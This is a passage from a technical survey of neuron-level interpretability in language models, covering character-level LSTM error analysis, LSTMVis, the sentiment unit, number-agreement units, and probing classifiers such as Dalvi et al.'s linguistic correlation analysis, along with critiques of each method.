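| n-gram | Any of nine n-gram models (*n* = 1 to 9) predicts the character correctly | 18% | 25,000 |
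| Memory | The word also occurs in the recent text (first letters excluded) | 6% | 8,000 |
| Rare words | The word occurs at most five times in the training text | 9% | 13,000 |
| Word model | The character follows a space, a quotation mark or a newline | 37% | 52,000 |
| Punctuation, then boosts | Punctuation marks, then characters that a fixed increase in probability lifts to 0.5 | about 30% | 42,000 |

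The memory oracle addresses a failure that Karpathy et al. illustrate with the sentence "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him." If the LSTM fails to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it almost always makes nearly the same errors on the second. It does much better on the second if it keeps training on the test text as it reads. The first "Mary" therefore contains useful information that the LSTM does not use when its weights are fixed.

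Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the oracles affects the shares. Suppose the LSTM misses the "y" in the second "Mary", and an n-gram model predicts it correctly from "Mar". The error then counts as an n-gram error, although a memory of the first "Mary" would have fixed it too. If the memory oracle had been applied first, its share would have been at least 6 percent. The 6 percent figure could also be too high, because this oracle accepts any match within a window of up to 5,000 characters, and most common words occur somewhere in a passage of that length.

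Some of the 37 percent of errors at the starts of words are unavoidable, because several words can usually follow in a novel, and even an ideal predictor would often give the right first letter a probability below 0.5. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that training over longer stretches of text could help, but the analysis can't show how many of these errors are avoidable.

### The effect of a larger network

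Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis with a two-layer LSTM of about 50,000 weights, one twenty-sixth the size of their best model. It made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the best model. Of the extra errors, 36,000 were n-gram errors, 5,000 fell under the boost oracles, and 3,000 were spread over the other categories. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that scaling had reduced almost only local errors, and that reducing the rest might require new architectures.

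It would be a mistake to infer that scaling nearly eliminated the local errors. The large model still had about 25,000 of them, so the small one must have had about 61,000:

| | Small LSTM | Large LSTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram errors | 61,000 | 25,000 | 59% |
| All other errors | 123,000 | 115,000 | 7% |

The contrast between the two rows is still large, but it comes from one pair of networks. Both were trained on the same 2.6 million characters, so the larger one saw no additional examples of rare words. Karpathy et al. also applied the n-gram oracle first, so when the larger network fixed an error that either local context or memory could have fixed, the gain counted as local. The comparison supports a claim about larger LSTMs trained on a fixed amount of text, but it does not test what happens when the amount of text also grows.

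### Repeated strings and scale since 2015

To fix the "Mary" failure, Karpathy and colleagues suggested a model that could attend to the recent history of the text. Transformers do this through attention, which lets the computation at each position use the vectors of earlier positions directly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raise the probability of the token that followed it. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues ablated heads that copy single tokens in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This experiment links a component to a behaviour, which the 2015 tests do not do.

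Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, put a list of nouns into a short story, repeated the list later, and compared language models' surprisal (−log₂ *p*) on the two occurrences. For GPT-2, a transformer, surprisal on a repeated list of ten nouns fell to 2 percent of its first value. For an LSTM with 182 million weights, it fell by only about 5 percent, and only when the nouns were related in meaning. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled GPT-2's attention weights, most of its advantage disappeared. Training data also mattered. For a transformer of similar size to GPT-2, trained on the LSTM's smaller corpus, surprisal on the repeated list was still 88 percent of its first value.

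Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a network with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy random strings that contain more information than the state can hold. This limit does not explain the "Mary" failure, since four letters contain only about 19 bits. The 2015 network had enough room for the name but had not learned to store and reuse it.

Models with attention also copy imperfectly. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion weights got worse at predicting a repeated random sequence as the repeat distance grew. Adding an output component for copying largely fixed this in models with full attention. Godey and Artzi attribute much of the component's benefit to a training bottleneck that arises with large vocabularies. Byte-level models, which are closer to the character networks of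 2015, did not improve with the component.

Later work on scale supports the 2015 conclusion only in part. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that transformer loss falls as a power law in model size, and that LSTMs match transformers early in a passage but not on later tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest target loss and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, though the largest models tested had fewer than 30 million weights. A better architecture and more scale thus each increased the benefit of the other.

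According to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower training loss than transformers with the same amount of computation. But a model with a low average loss can still be poor at copying. Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba, another model with a fixed-size state, predicted ordinary text better than transformers of similar size but was much worse at copying and looking up information from its input.

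## Case studies of single units in recurrent networks after 2015

Between 2016 and 2019, four studies of recurrent networks took three steps that Karpathy and colleagues had not: ranking a cell's inputs, checking a label against text whose structure was known in advance, and changing a cell's value to see what happened.

### Ranked contexts in a caption network

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) ran an input search on text in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. They called it "top K contexts", after the "top K images" of a 2015 vision study by Zhou and colleagues. They also cite Erhan and colleagues and Karpathy and colleagues, making a connection between vision and language that is missing from the reference list of Karpathy and colleagues' 2015 paper.

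Their network learned from captioned photographs. It has two GRUs that share word vectors. TEXTUAL predicts the next word of the caption, so it is a language model. VISUAL processes the whole caption and predicts a vector that represents the photograph. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden state of either GRU.

Kádár and colleagues fed the validation captions through the network word by word and ranked all word positions for each neuron. For the top positions, they printed the last three or five words read. One TEXTUAL neuron had "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing" near the top, and they describe it as responding to a vehicle followed by a verb of transport. A VISUAL neuron responded to home electronics. Another TEXTUAL neuron's five printed examples include "vegetables on a" twice. They evidently didn't filter out near-copies, so five examples can contain fewer than five separate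 observations.

To choose further neurons for display, Kádár et al. trained a classifier to predict each word's grammatical role from the activations and the last few words. For each role, they took the five neurons with the largest absolute weights. One VISUAL neuron with a large weight for conjuncts (like "pepper" in "salt and pepper") had top contexts ending in "and". Since "and" is not a conjunct, they infer that the neuron stays active into the next word. But they do not report the weight's sign, and a negative weight would explain the same list without memory, because a high value at "and" would count as evidence that the current word is not a conjunct. Their activation traces are better evidence of memory, since some VISUAL neurons respond to a topical word and stay active until the caption ends.

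They also made one comparison across all the neurons, so its result does not depend on which examples they picked. They measured how much information each neuron's activation carries about the recent words and about their grammatical roles. Relative to the VISUAL neurons, the TEXTUAL neurons were much more informative about grammatical roles than about words.

The *omission score* addresses a different question, namely how much each word contributes to the network's final state:

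omission(*i*, *S*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*S*), *h*(*S*∖*i*))

Here *h*(*S*) is the hidden state at the end of sentence *S*, and *S*∖*i* is the sentence without its *i*-th word. To score "black" in "the black dog is running", one compares the final states for that sentence and for "the dog is running". The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In VISUAL, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs. When Kádár and colleagues deleted "baby" from a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, the best-matching photograph changed to one of a man on a bed. TEXTUAL's scores were more even across word types and higher towards the end of the sentence. This may be partly because the scores were measured at the end of the caption, when a model that predicts the next word gains little from retaining early words. The scores describe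 the whole vector rather than single neurons. Deleting words in the same way could show which word activates a single neuron, which a ranked list does not show, but Kádár and colleagues do not report that experiment.

### Matching cells to text in LSTMVis

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built an interactive tool that starts from a piece of text instead of a neuron. It works on any vector that changes over time, though they found LSTM cell values easiest to use. A search has three steps:

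1. The user selects a stretch of text and sets a threshold ℓ.
2. The tool finds all cells that are at or above ℓ throughout the stretch. The user can also require them to be below ℓ on the word before or after it.
3. The tool looks for other stretches in the dataset where the same cells are on, ranks them by the number of shared cells, and displays the top 50.

This amounts to an input search for a group of cells, which the user picks out by giving an example.

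Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of parentheses and digits. Parentheses nest up to four deep, and each digit is the current depth, as in "(1(2(3(44)3)2)1)". They trained a two-layer LSTM with 300 cells per layer to predict the next symbol. Because the depth at every position is known, a user can immediately check whether the retrieved stretches have the right depth.

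Suppose the network has just three relevant cells. Cell A is on at depth 1 and deeper, cell B at depth 3 and deeper, and cell C only at depth 4. The user selects "(4".

| Stretch | Cells on throughout | Shared with the selection |
|---|---|---|
| "(4" (selected) | A, B, C | 3 |
| "(444" | A, B, C | 3 |
| "(3" | A, B | 2 |
| "(1" | A | 1 |

The other stretches at depth 4 come first, even if they are longer than the selection. If the user also requires the cells to be off just before the selection, A and B are excluded because both are already on at depth 3. That leaves only C, and "(3" no longer matches.

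In the real network, several cells were on across "(4", and the search returned stretches of various lengths at depth 4. Strobelt et al. take this to confirm that LSTMs can count nested parentheses. However, the digits indicate the depth, so a cell could follow the most recent digit and add one at the next opening parenthesis, without keeping count over longer distances. A version of the language with fewer digits would be a stricter test. Strobelt et al. don't report how often any one cell matches the known depth.

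Strobelt and colleagues also trained an LSTM on ordinary English text from the *Wall Street Journal* and selected the phrase "a very marked improvement". The matches were all noun phrases, many with different first words. They note that their tool cannot confirm a hypothesis, so they followed this up outside it by recording which cells were on across each labelled noun phrase and verb phrase, then projecting these patterns onto two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase formed largely separate clusters. This is evidence that the on-off pattern across many cells distinguishes the two kinds of phrase, but not that any single cell does.

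### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger network, a variant of the LSTM with one layer of 4,096 cells. Its only training task was to predict the next byte (roughly a character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, and training took about a month.

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit with a linear classifier rather than by ranking text. They trained the classifier to predict whether a review was positive or negative from the final values of all 4,096 cells after the network had read it. They used an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. The classifier worked well with very few labelled examples, which suggested that only a few cells mattered. When they inspected the weights, one cell's weight stood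 out from the others.

Radford and colleagues found a single cell whose final values on IMDB film reviews fell into two separate groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this cell classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used the network's whole state. They conclude that this cell holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains.

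That conclusion does not follow, because other cells could hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the unit from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. The table gives their accuracies on four sets of reviews, the first three of which consist of short texts.

| Input to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
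|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 cells | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on SST it rose slightly. A classifier can therefore do without the unit, although the unit alone is nearly sufficient for classifying long reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also tested 1,000 random sets of 100 cells, most of which outperformed the sentiment unit on SST. This is further evidence that the information is spread across many cells, but it does little to make the unit less remarkable, since each set had 100 cells.

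Their other test examined the practice of reading the state only at the end of a text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence lowered the full-state classifier's accuracy from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. Radford and colleagues had already described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

To test whether the language model uses the unit to predict text, Radford and colleagues held it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. The reviews were mostly enthusiastic at +1 ("Best hammock ever!") and mostly complaints at −1. Deleting the unit from a classifier's input can't test this, because it doesn't change the language model.

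Radford and colleagues print five samples for each setting, but they do not count results over a larger number or compare the effect with that of holding other cells at the same values. Three of the five negative samples open with some praise, such as "Great little item." They suggest that this reflects the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit influences the tone of the text, but not how strongly or reliably.

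Researchers have since studied sentiment in transformers mostly as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) also identifies single neurons in GPT-2 small that contribute to such a direction. One seems to respond to words like "however" when they follow something negative.

In these newer networks, too, what a classifier can read differs from what the model uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from each of two Qwen2.5 models. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on these directions correctly labelled 89 to 91 percent of tweets as positive or negative. Yet removing the directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals matched for size.

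### The number units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, asked how a network produces the correct verb form in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". The verb must agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. The researchers used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, which had learned to predict words from Wikipedia text. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. Most of the tests used artificial sentences, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, so they could vary one factor at a time.

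Ablating either of two units greatly reduced accuracy, unit 988 only when the subject was singular and unit 776 only when it was plural. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without 988 (singular) | Without 776 (plural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
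| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | 82 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |

Lakretz and colleagues say that ablation reduced accuracy to around chance (50 percent) whenever the two nouns differed in number. This is true of most of these rows, but not of the 63.7 percent result. On a set of natural sentences, ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect, so they might have missed the singular unit without the artificial sentences.

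Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and cell value of each number unit word by word, which shows how the units work. When a singular subject arrives, the forget gate of unit 988 clears the old content and the input gate lets in a strongly negative value. The input gate then largely closes and the forget gate stays open, so "cars" cannot overwrite the value stored at "boy". With a plural subject, the input gate stays mostly shut and the cell remains much closer to zero. Setting the unit to zero therefore leaves it roughly as a plural subject would, which probably explains why the effect of ablation is one-sided.

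Something must control when these gates open and close. Lakretz et al. trained a regression model to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure, and examined the units with the largest weights, called syntax units. One of them, unit 1150, stays highly active from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. It has strongly positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strongly negative connections to their input gates, so while it is active, the number units tend to keep their content and new nouns tend not to change it. Ablating the syntax units as a group reduced accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun. Lakretz et al. do not report ablating unit 1150 alone, so the evidence for its particular role comes from its activity and connections.

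Ablating unit 776 or unit 988 did not reduce accuracy much on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because other units also encode the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these *short-range* units. They encode the number of the most recent noun, so in "the boy near the cars" they switch from singular to plural at "cars". Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten. The network therefore encodes subject number in two forms, and only the long-range form persists across an intervening noun. Tests limited to easy sentences would have made units 776 and 988 seem unimportant.

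### From one network to many

A case study can show that a unit exists and matters in one network. Lakretz and colleagues' ablations show this most convincingly because they tested every unit on the same task and measured the resulting loss. They found two units out of 1,300, which is a complete count for long-distance number agreement in that network. This count does not show what fraction of the 1,300 units have some function that a person could name. Estimating that fraction would require judging a random sample of units by a fixed criterion, which none of the four studies did. The closest is a remark by Strobelt and colleagues that, in text, they rarely found single cells with a clear meaning, apart from cells for quotes, brackets and commas.

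There is better evidence on how often the same kind of unit appears in different networks. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the review network, and it also developed a sentiment unit, with the signs for positive and negative reversed. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a verb-tense neuron in one translation network and correlated neurons in others.

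Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. For sentences with a plural subject and a singular intervening noun, ablating fewer than four units reduced every network to chance performance. In 19 networks, the top-ranked units stored number with the same pattern of gate activity as in English. Seven of those networks used one unit for both numbers, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural, instead of a unit specialised for one number. Grammatical gender also depended on very few units.

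Ablation on simple sentences had identified only a small number of long-range units, which led to a prediction about harder sentences. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store "boy" and "farmer" at the same time. If "boy" already occupies the long-range units, the network should fail on "watches". On Italian sentences of this kind, the network did fall below chance on the inner verb, whereas human readers made more errors there but stayed above chance.

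It is less clear that a handful of units would be as decisive in current language models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, treating each dimension of a layer's output as a unit. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they ablated the 1 percent of units that best distinguished correct from incorrect sentences, which is 768 units in GPT2-XL, the smallest model. This lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in DeepSeek, so the size of the effect in one model poorly predicts its size in another, even when their designs are similar.

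## Correlation with labelled text in Dalvi et al. 2019

Input search starts with a neuron and looks for text that activates it. Dalvi and colleagues did the reverse, starting with text labelled with concepts such as "noun" or "month of the year" and looking for the neurons whose activations best predict each label. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), three of them, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, call the step from a neuron to a concept "Concept Search" and the step from a concept to neurons "Neuron Search". They use these names only for methods that compare activation statistics and list classifiers like the one in the 2019 paper separately, although that classifier also takes a concept and returns neurons.

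Starting from labels lets a researcher score every neuron in the network, because nobody has to judge each one by eye. But the search can only find properties that someone has labelled.

Dalvi et al. studied translation networks and LSTM language models. They call each entry in a word's vector a neuron. The translation encoder's 2,000 neurons come from two LSTM layers, each with 500 units per reading direction. Dalvi et al. ran 20,000 sentences through the encoder and recorded all the activations for each word. Most of the labels came from automatic taggers, so a part-of-speech prediction counts as correct if it agrees with the tagger.

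### Linguistic correlation analysis

The method, which they call linguistic correlation analysis, trains a logistic regression classifier to predict a word's label from its activations. Let **z** be the vector of activations for a word and θₗ the classifier's weights for label *l*, one weight per neuron. The classifier multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the sums for all labels into probabilities:

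*P*(*l*) = exp(θₗ · **z**) / Σₘ exp(θₘ · **z**), with the sum over all labels *m*.

Training minimises

−Σ log *P*(correct label) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term shrinks as the correct labels become more probable. The other two form the elastic-net penalty. The λ₁ term, the sum of the absolute weights, is the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues used in finding their sentiment unit. The λ₂ term is the sum of the squared weights.

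The two penalties treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and their weights must add up to 2. The absolute values in the λ₁ penalty add up to 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1. The squares add up to 4 if one neuron gets all the weight, but only to 2 if each gets 1. Without the squared term, the classifier could drop one of two equally informative neurons, which would then look irrelevant.

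Dalvi et al. set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001 after trying a grid of values on English part-of-speech tags. This lowered accuracy from 94.0 to 93.4 percent, and they used the same values for every other task.

To rank neurons for one label, Dalvi et al. sort them by the absolute value of their weights. To rank them for a set of labels, they choose a percentage *p* and, for each label, list the top neurons that together account for *p* percent of that label's total absolute weight. Then they raise *p* and add any new neurons to the list. The example below has four neurons, two tags and invented weights. Each percentage is a share of the tag's total.

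| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (40%) | 0.1 (5%) |
| B | −3 (30%) | 0.1 (5%) |
| C | 2 (20%) | −0.2 (10%) |
| D | 1 (10%) | 1.6 (80%) |

| *p* | Needed for "noun" | Needed for "verb" | New on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | D | A, D |
| 40% | A | D | none |
| 60% | A, B | D | B |
| 80% | A, B, C | D | C |

The final order is A and D, then B, then C. The published algorithm does not specify how to order neurons that enter at the same step. D would come last if the neurons were ranked by largest absolute weight, but it enters at the start because it holds most of the weight for "verb". B's negative weight counts as much as a positive one, since a neuron whose activation is reliably low on nouns also helps identify them.

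A weight also depends on the scale of the activations. If one neuron varies between −0.1 and 0.1 and another between −1 and 1, the first needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, and the penalty discourages large weights. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend rescaling every neuron to the same mean and variance before training a probe. (A probe is any classifier trained on activations in this way.)

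### Part-of-speech tags in the top and bottom neurons

On English part-of-speech tags, the translation model's classifier was 93.5 percent accurate. The baseline was 91.6 percent accurate using a look-up table that gives each word its most frequent tag and unknown words the most frequent tag overall. Most tags can therefore be predicted from the word alone.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking by setting all but the selected neurons to zero and reusing the trained classifier, and by training a new classifier on the selected neurons alone.

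| Neurons kept | Same classifier (%) | New classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Top tenth | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom tenth | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top fifth | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom fifth | 21.5 | 87.2 |

The contrast between 69.8 and 15.8 percent is less impressive than it looks. The bottom neurons are the ones the classifier gave tiny weights, so it can hardly predict anything from them. When the penalty was so strong that the classifier learned nothing, its accuracy on this task was 14.3 percent.

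Retraining is the fairer test, and it reduces the gap from 54 points to 8.5. The 200 lowest-ranked neurons evidently carry a good deal of information about parts of speech, but the original classifier didn't rely on them because the same information was available elsewhere. A low rank therefore doesn't mean that a neuron lacks the information. Dalvi et al. conclude that the information is spread across the network, though unevenly. They report no result for a random tenth of the neurons, so we can't tell how much of the 89.1 percent is due to the ranking. Even the top fifth, at 91.2 percent, does slightly worse than the look-up table, so these accuracies can't show that the selected neurons encode more than the identity of common words.

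Dalvi and colleagues state that their classifiers beat the look-up table baseline in every case but one, French part-of-speech tags in the language model (92.4 against 92.8 percent). They overlook a second exception, French morphology (details such as tense, person and number) in the translation model, where the classifier scored 88.0 percent and the baseline 89.5.

Dalvi et al. also compared the translation models with the language models. After retraining, the top tenth of neurons beat the bottom tenth by an average of 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. They speculate that translation models distribute information more widely, but acknowledge that the difference could be due to architecture, since the language models read in only one direction. A one-directional network with layers of the same size would also have half as many neurons, so its bottom tenth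 would be about 100 neurons instead of 200.

### Focused and distributed properties

Dalvi et al. measured how concentrated a property is by counting the neurons that together hold 25 percent of its weight. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and the semantic tag for locations each needed several dozen neurons. The full stop, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten, and months needed just a couple.

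Dalvi et al. describe this as a difference between open classes of words, which keep gaining members, and closed classes. The number of words in each class may be enough to explain the difference. There are only twelve months, so one or two neurons that respond to their names could be enough to identify them, whereas a classifier for nouns has to cover thousands of words with little in common. The counts also depend on the penalty, because a larger λ₁ would concentrate the weight for every label in fewer neurons.

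Some neurons ranked highly for several labels. One neuron for the future tense in the part-of-speech task matched several neurons for the third person singular and plural of the future in the morphological task. Dalvi et al. infer that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But the labels themselves form a hierarchy, so a neuron that helps to predict "future" should also help with "future, third person singular". The example comes from French morphology, where the translation model's classifier did worse than the look-up table.

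### Top ten words for three neurons

Input search enters the 2019 paper as a way to inspect individual neurons, with the ten words that activate each one most:

| Neuron | Label | Top ten words |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Month | August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December |
| 1960 | Negation | no, No, not, nothing, nor, neither, or, none, whether, appeal |
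| 1590 | Number | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |

The labels are reasonable, but two of the lists include a word that doesn't fit. "Presidential" ranks sixth for the month neuron, ahead of April, while March, June and November are missing. "Appeal" has no obvious connection with negation. The text comes from United Nations documents, and the encoder reads in both directions, so the neuron's value at "presidential" can depend on a nearby date. Readers could check this if the paper showed the sentences. Dalvi and colleagues also don't say whether they ranked words by average activation or by the single highest value, which could come from one odd sentence. All ten entries in the number list have two digits, so the list doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to years or to "three".

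Neuron 1902 is strongly positive on third-person present verbs ("Supports") and strongly negative on past forms ("misappropriated"). Its top ten activations alone would presumably suggest a present-tense neuron, so the lowest values are worth reading too. The classifier can capture both patterns, because it can give the same neuron a positive weight for one tense and a negative weight for the other.

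Dalvi et al. released their code as part of NeuroX, a toolkit for finding and examining individual neurons, and used the same software to make their activation displays. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes the toolkit as focused on machine translation. NeuroX later added several competing ranking methods. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) presents a later version of the classifier method as a way to find neurons for any external property.

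### Cross-model correlation

The second method in the 2019 paper needs no labels. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that if a neuron matters for the task, separately trained networks will develop something similar. They trained three networks with the same settings on different thirds of the data, and gave neuron *j* of network *i* the score

score(*i*, *j*) = max ρ(*M*ᵢⱼ, *M*ᵢ′ⱼ′), over all other networks *i*′ and all their neurons *j*′.

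*M*ᵢⱼ is the list of the neuron's activations over a test text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 when two lists rise and fall together and −1 when one falls as the other rises. A neuron whose best match in any other network correlates at 0.9 ranks above one whose best match correlates at 0.6. The formula as printed has no absolute value, so a neuron in another network with a correlation of −0.9 would not count as a match. This could matter because the sign of a neuron is arbitrary, as the reversed sentiment unit in Donnelly and Roegiest's network showed.

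To test the ranking, Dalvi et al. set neurons to zero in the translation model and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5 percent of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by about 0.5. They also ranked neurons by variance and by distance from the mean, which requires only one network. Fewer than 10 percent of the top 50 neurons in these rankings were also in the original top 50, and zeroing neurons in these orders lowered BLEU less.

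Many of the top cross-model neurons track a word's position in the sentence. The example shown is strongly negative at the start, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting such a neuron to zero therefore gives every word the value normally found mid-sentence. Part of the loss in BLEU may come from this incorrect position signal, and not only from the missing information.

Dalvi and colleagues also ablated the translation model's neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech and semantic classifiers. This did less damage than ablating from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than ablating from the bottom. The neurons that best predict these labels are therefore not the ones translation depends on most.

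### Changing tense in a translation

In a companion study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues extended the cross-model method. They trained 18 networks, three for each of five target languages and three that reproduce the English input. They used the absolute correlation and added a stricter score, which is the lowest of a neuron's best matches across the other networks. A neuron with best matches of 0.9 in one network and 0.3 in another scores 0.9 by the original measure and 0.3 by the stricter one.

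The study also tests numerically for a kind of cell that Karpathy and colleagues had only illustrated. For each translation network, Bau and colleagues used the F₁ score to measure how well single neurons predict whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. The score is 1 for perfect detection and falls with both misses and false alarms. The best neuron scored above 0.5 in 13 of 15 networks, with a maximum of 0.76, while the second-best never exceeded 0.44. Most networks therefore had one neuron that stood out for this property, though it was far from a perfect detector.

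Another neuron, found by cross-model correlation, was strongly active on numbers at the beginning of a sentence but not elsewhere, apparently because the documents contain numbered lists. Nobody would have labelled text for that property in advance.

Bau et al. then tried to control translations. They looked for encoder neurons that predict a property of the translated word, such as its tense, and set them to new values for each word they wanted to change. The new value lies on the line through the neuron's average for the current property and its average for the desired one, and an adjustable factor sets how far along. Changing one neuron turned past into present in 67 percent of cases and present into past in 49 percent. Number and gender were harder to change, with success rates of 37 and 21 percent even when they changed five neurons. At the best setting for tense, the intervention lowered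 the BLEU score by about 2 points.

The examples that Bau and colleagues print include neurons set to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so these neurons could never reach such values on their own. The experiment shows that the decoder responds to the neuron in a way that fits its label, but it is weaker evidence of how much the decoder relies on the neuron in normal translation. Bau and colleagues also give no success rate for changing randomly chosen neurons.

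### Pretrained transformers

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the classifier method to three pre-trained transformers (BERT, XLNet and a transformer version of ELMo) and one pre-trained LSTM (the original ELMo). For each word, they joined the outputs of all layers into one vector, which gives 9,984 neurons for BERT. They then added neurons from the top of the ranking until a classifier retrained on them came within half a percentage point of the accuracy with all neurons.

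In BERT, 400 neurons were enough to predict part-of-speech tags with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 96.0 percent for the full set. Dividing sentences into phrases required 1,000 neurons, and predicting a much richer set of syntactic tags required 1,500. In the transformer version of ELMo, predicting those syntactic tags required a third of all neurons.

Durrani et al. also measured how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, every word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only succeed by recognising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With all BERT neurons, selectivity on part-of-speech tags was 14.5 points, which means accuracy on the random tags was about 82 percent. With the top 400 neurons, selectivity rose to 31.7 points and accuracy on the random tags fell to about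 64 percent. Using fewer neurons reduced memorisation considerably, but a probe that gets 64 percent of random tags right is still recognising many words.

They replaced the manual choice of λ₁ and λ₂, which they call cumbersome and error-prone, with an automatic search that favors settings where the top 20 percent of neurons do much better than the bottom 20 percent. They then present this gap as evidence for the ranking, although they had chosen λ₁ and λ₂ partly to produce it. The comparison with random neurons is more informative. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, accuracy was 90 percent with the top 20 percent of neurons and 28 percent with a random 20 percent. For the syntactic tags, the difference was small, 75 against 71 percent.

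In XLNet and both ELMo models, the top neurons for parts of speech were mostly in lower layers and those for syntax in higher ones, while in BERT both groups were spread over all layers. This result comes from comparing one classifier's weights across all the layers, so differences in the scale of activations between layers could distort it.

### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A model may contain information that it never uses. Belinkov and Glass warned about this in their 2018 survey. In their example, a classifier could identify the tense from a translation system's vectors about 90 percent of the time, but only 79 percent of the translations had the correct tense.

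Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied the objection to neuron rankings. Belinkov had also co-authored the 2019 paper. They identified two errors in the usual procedure. Researchers judge a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, which confuses a good ranking with a good classifier. Researchers also test whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

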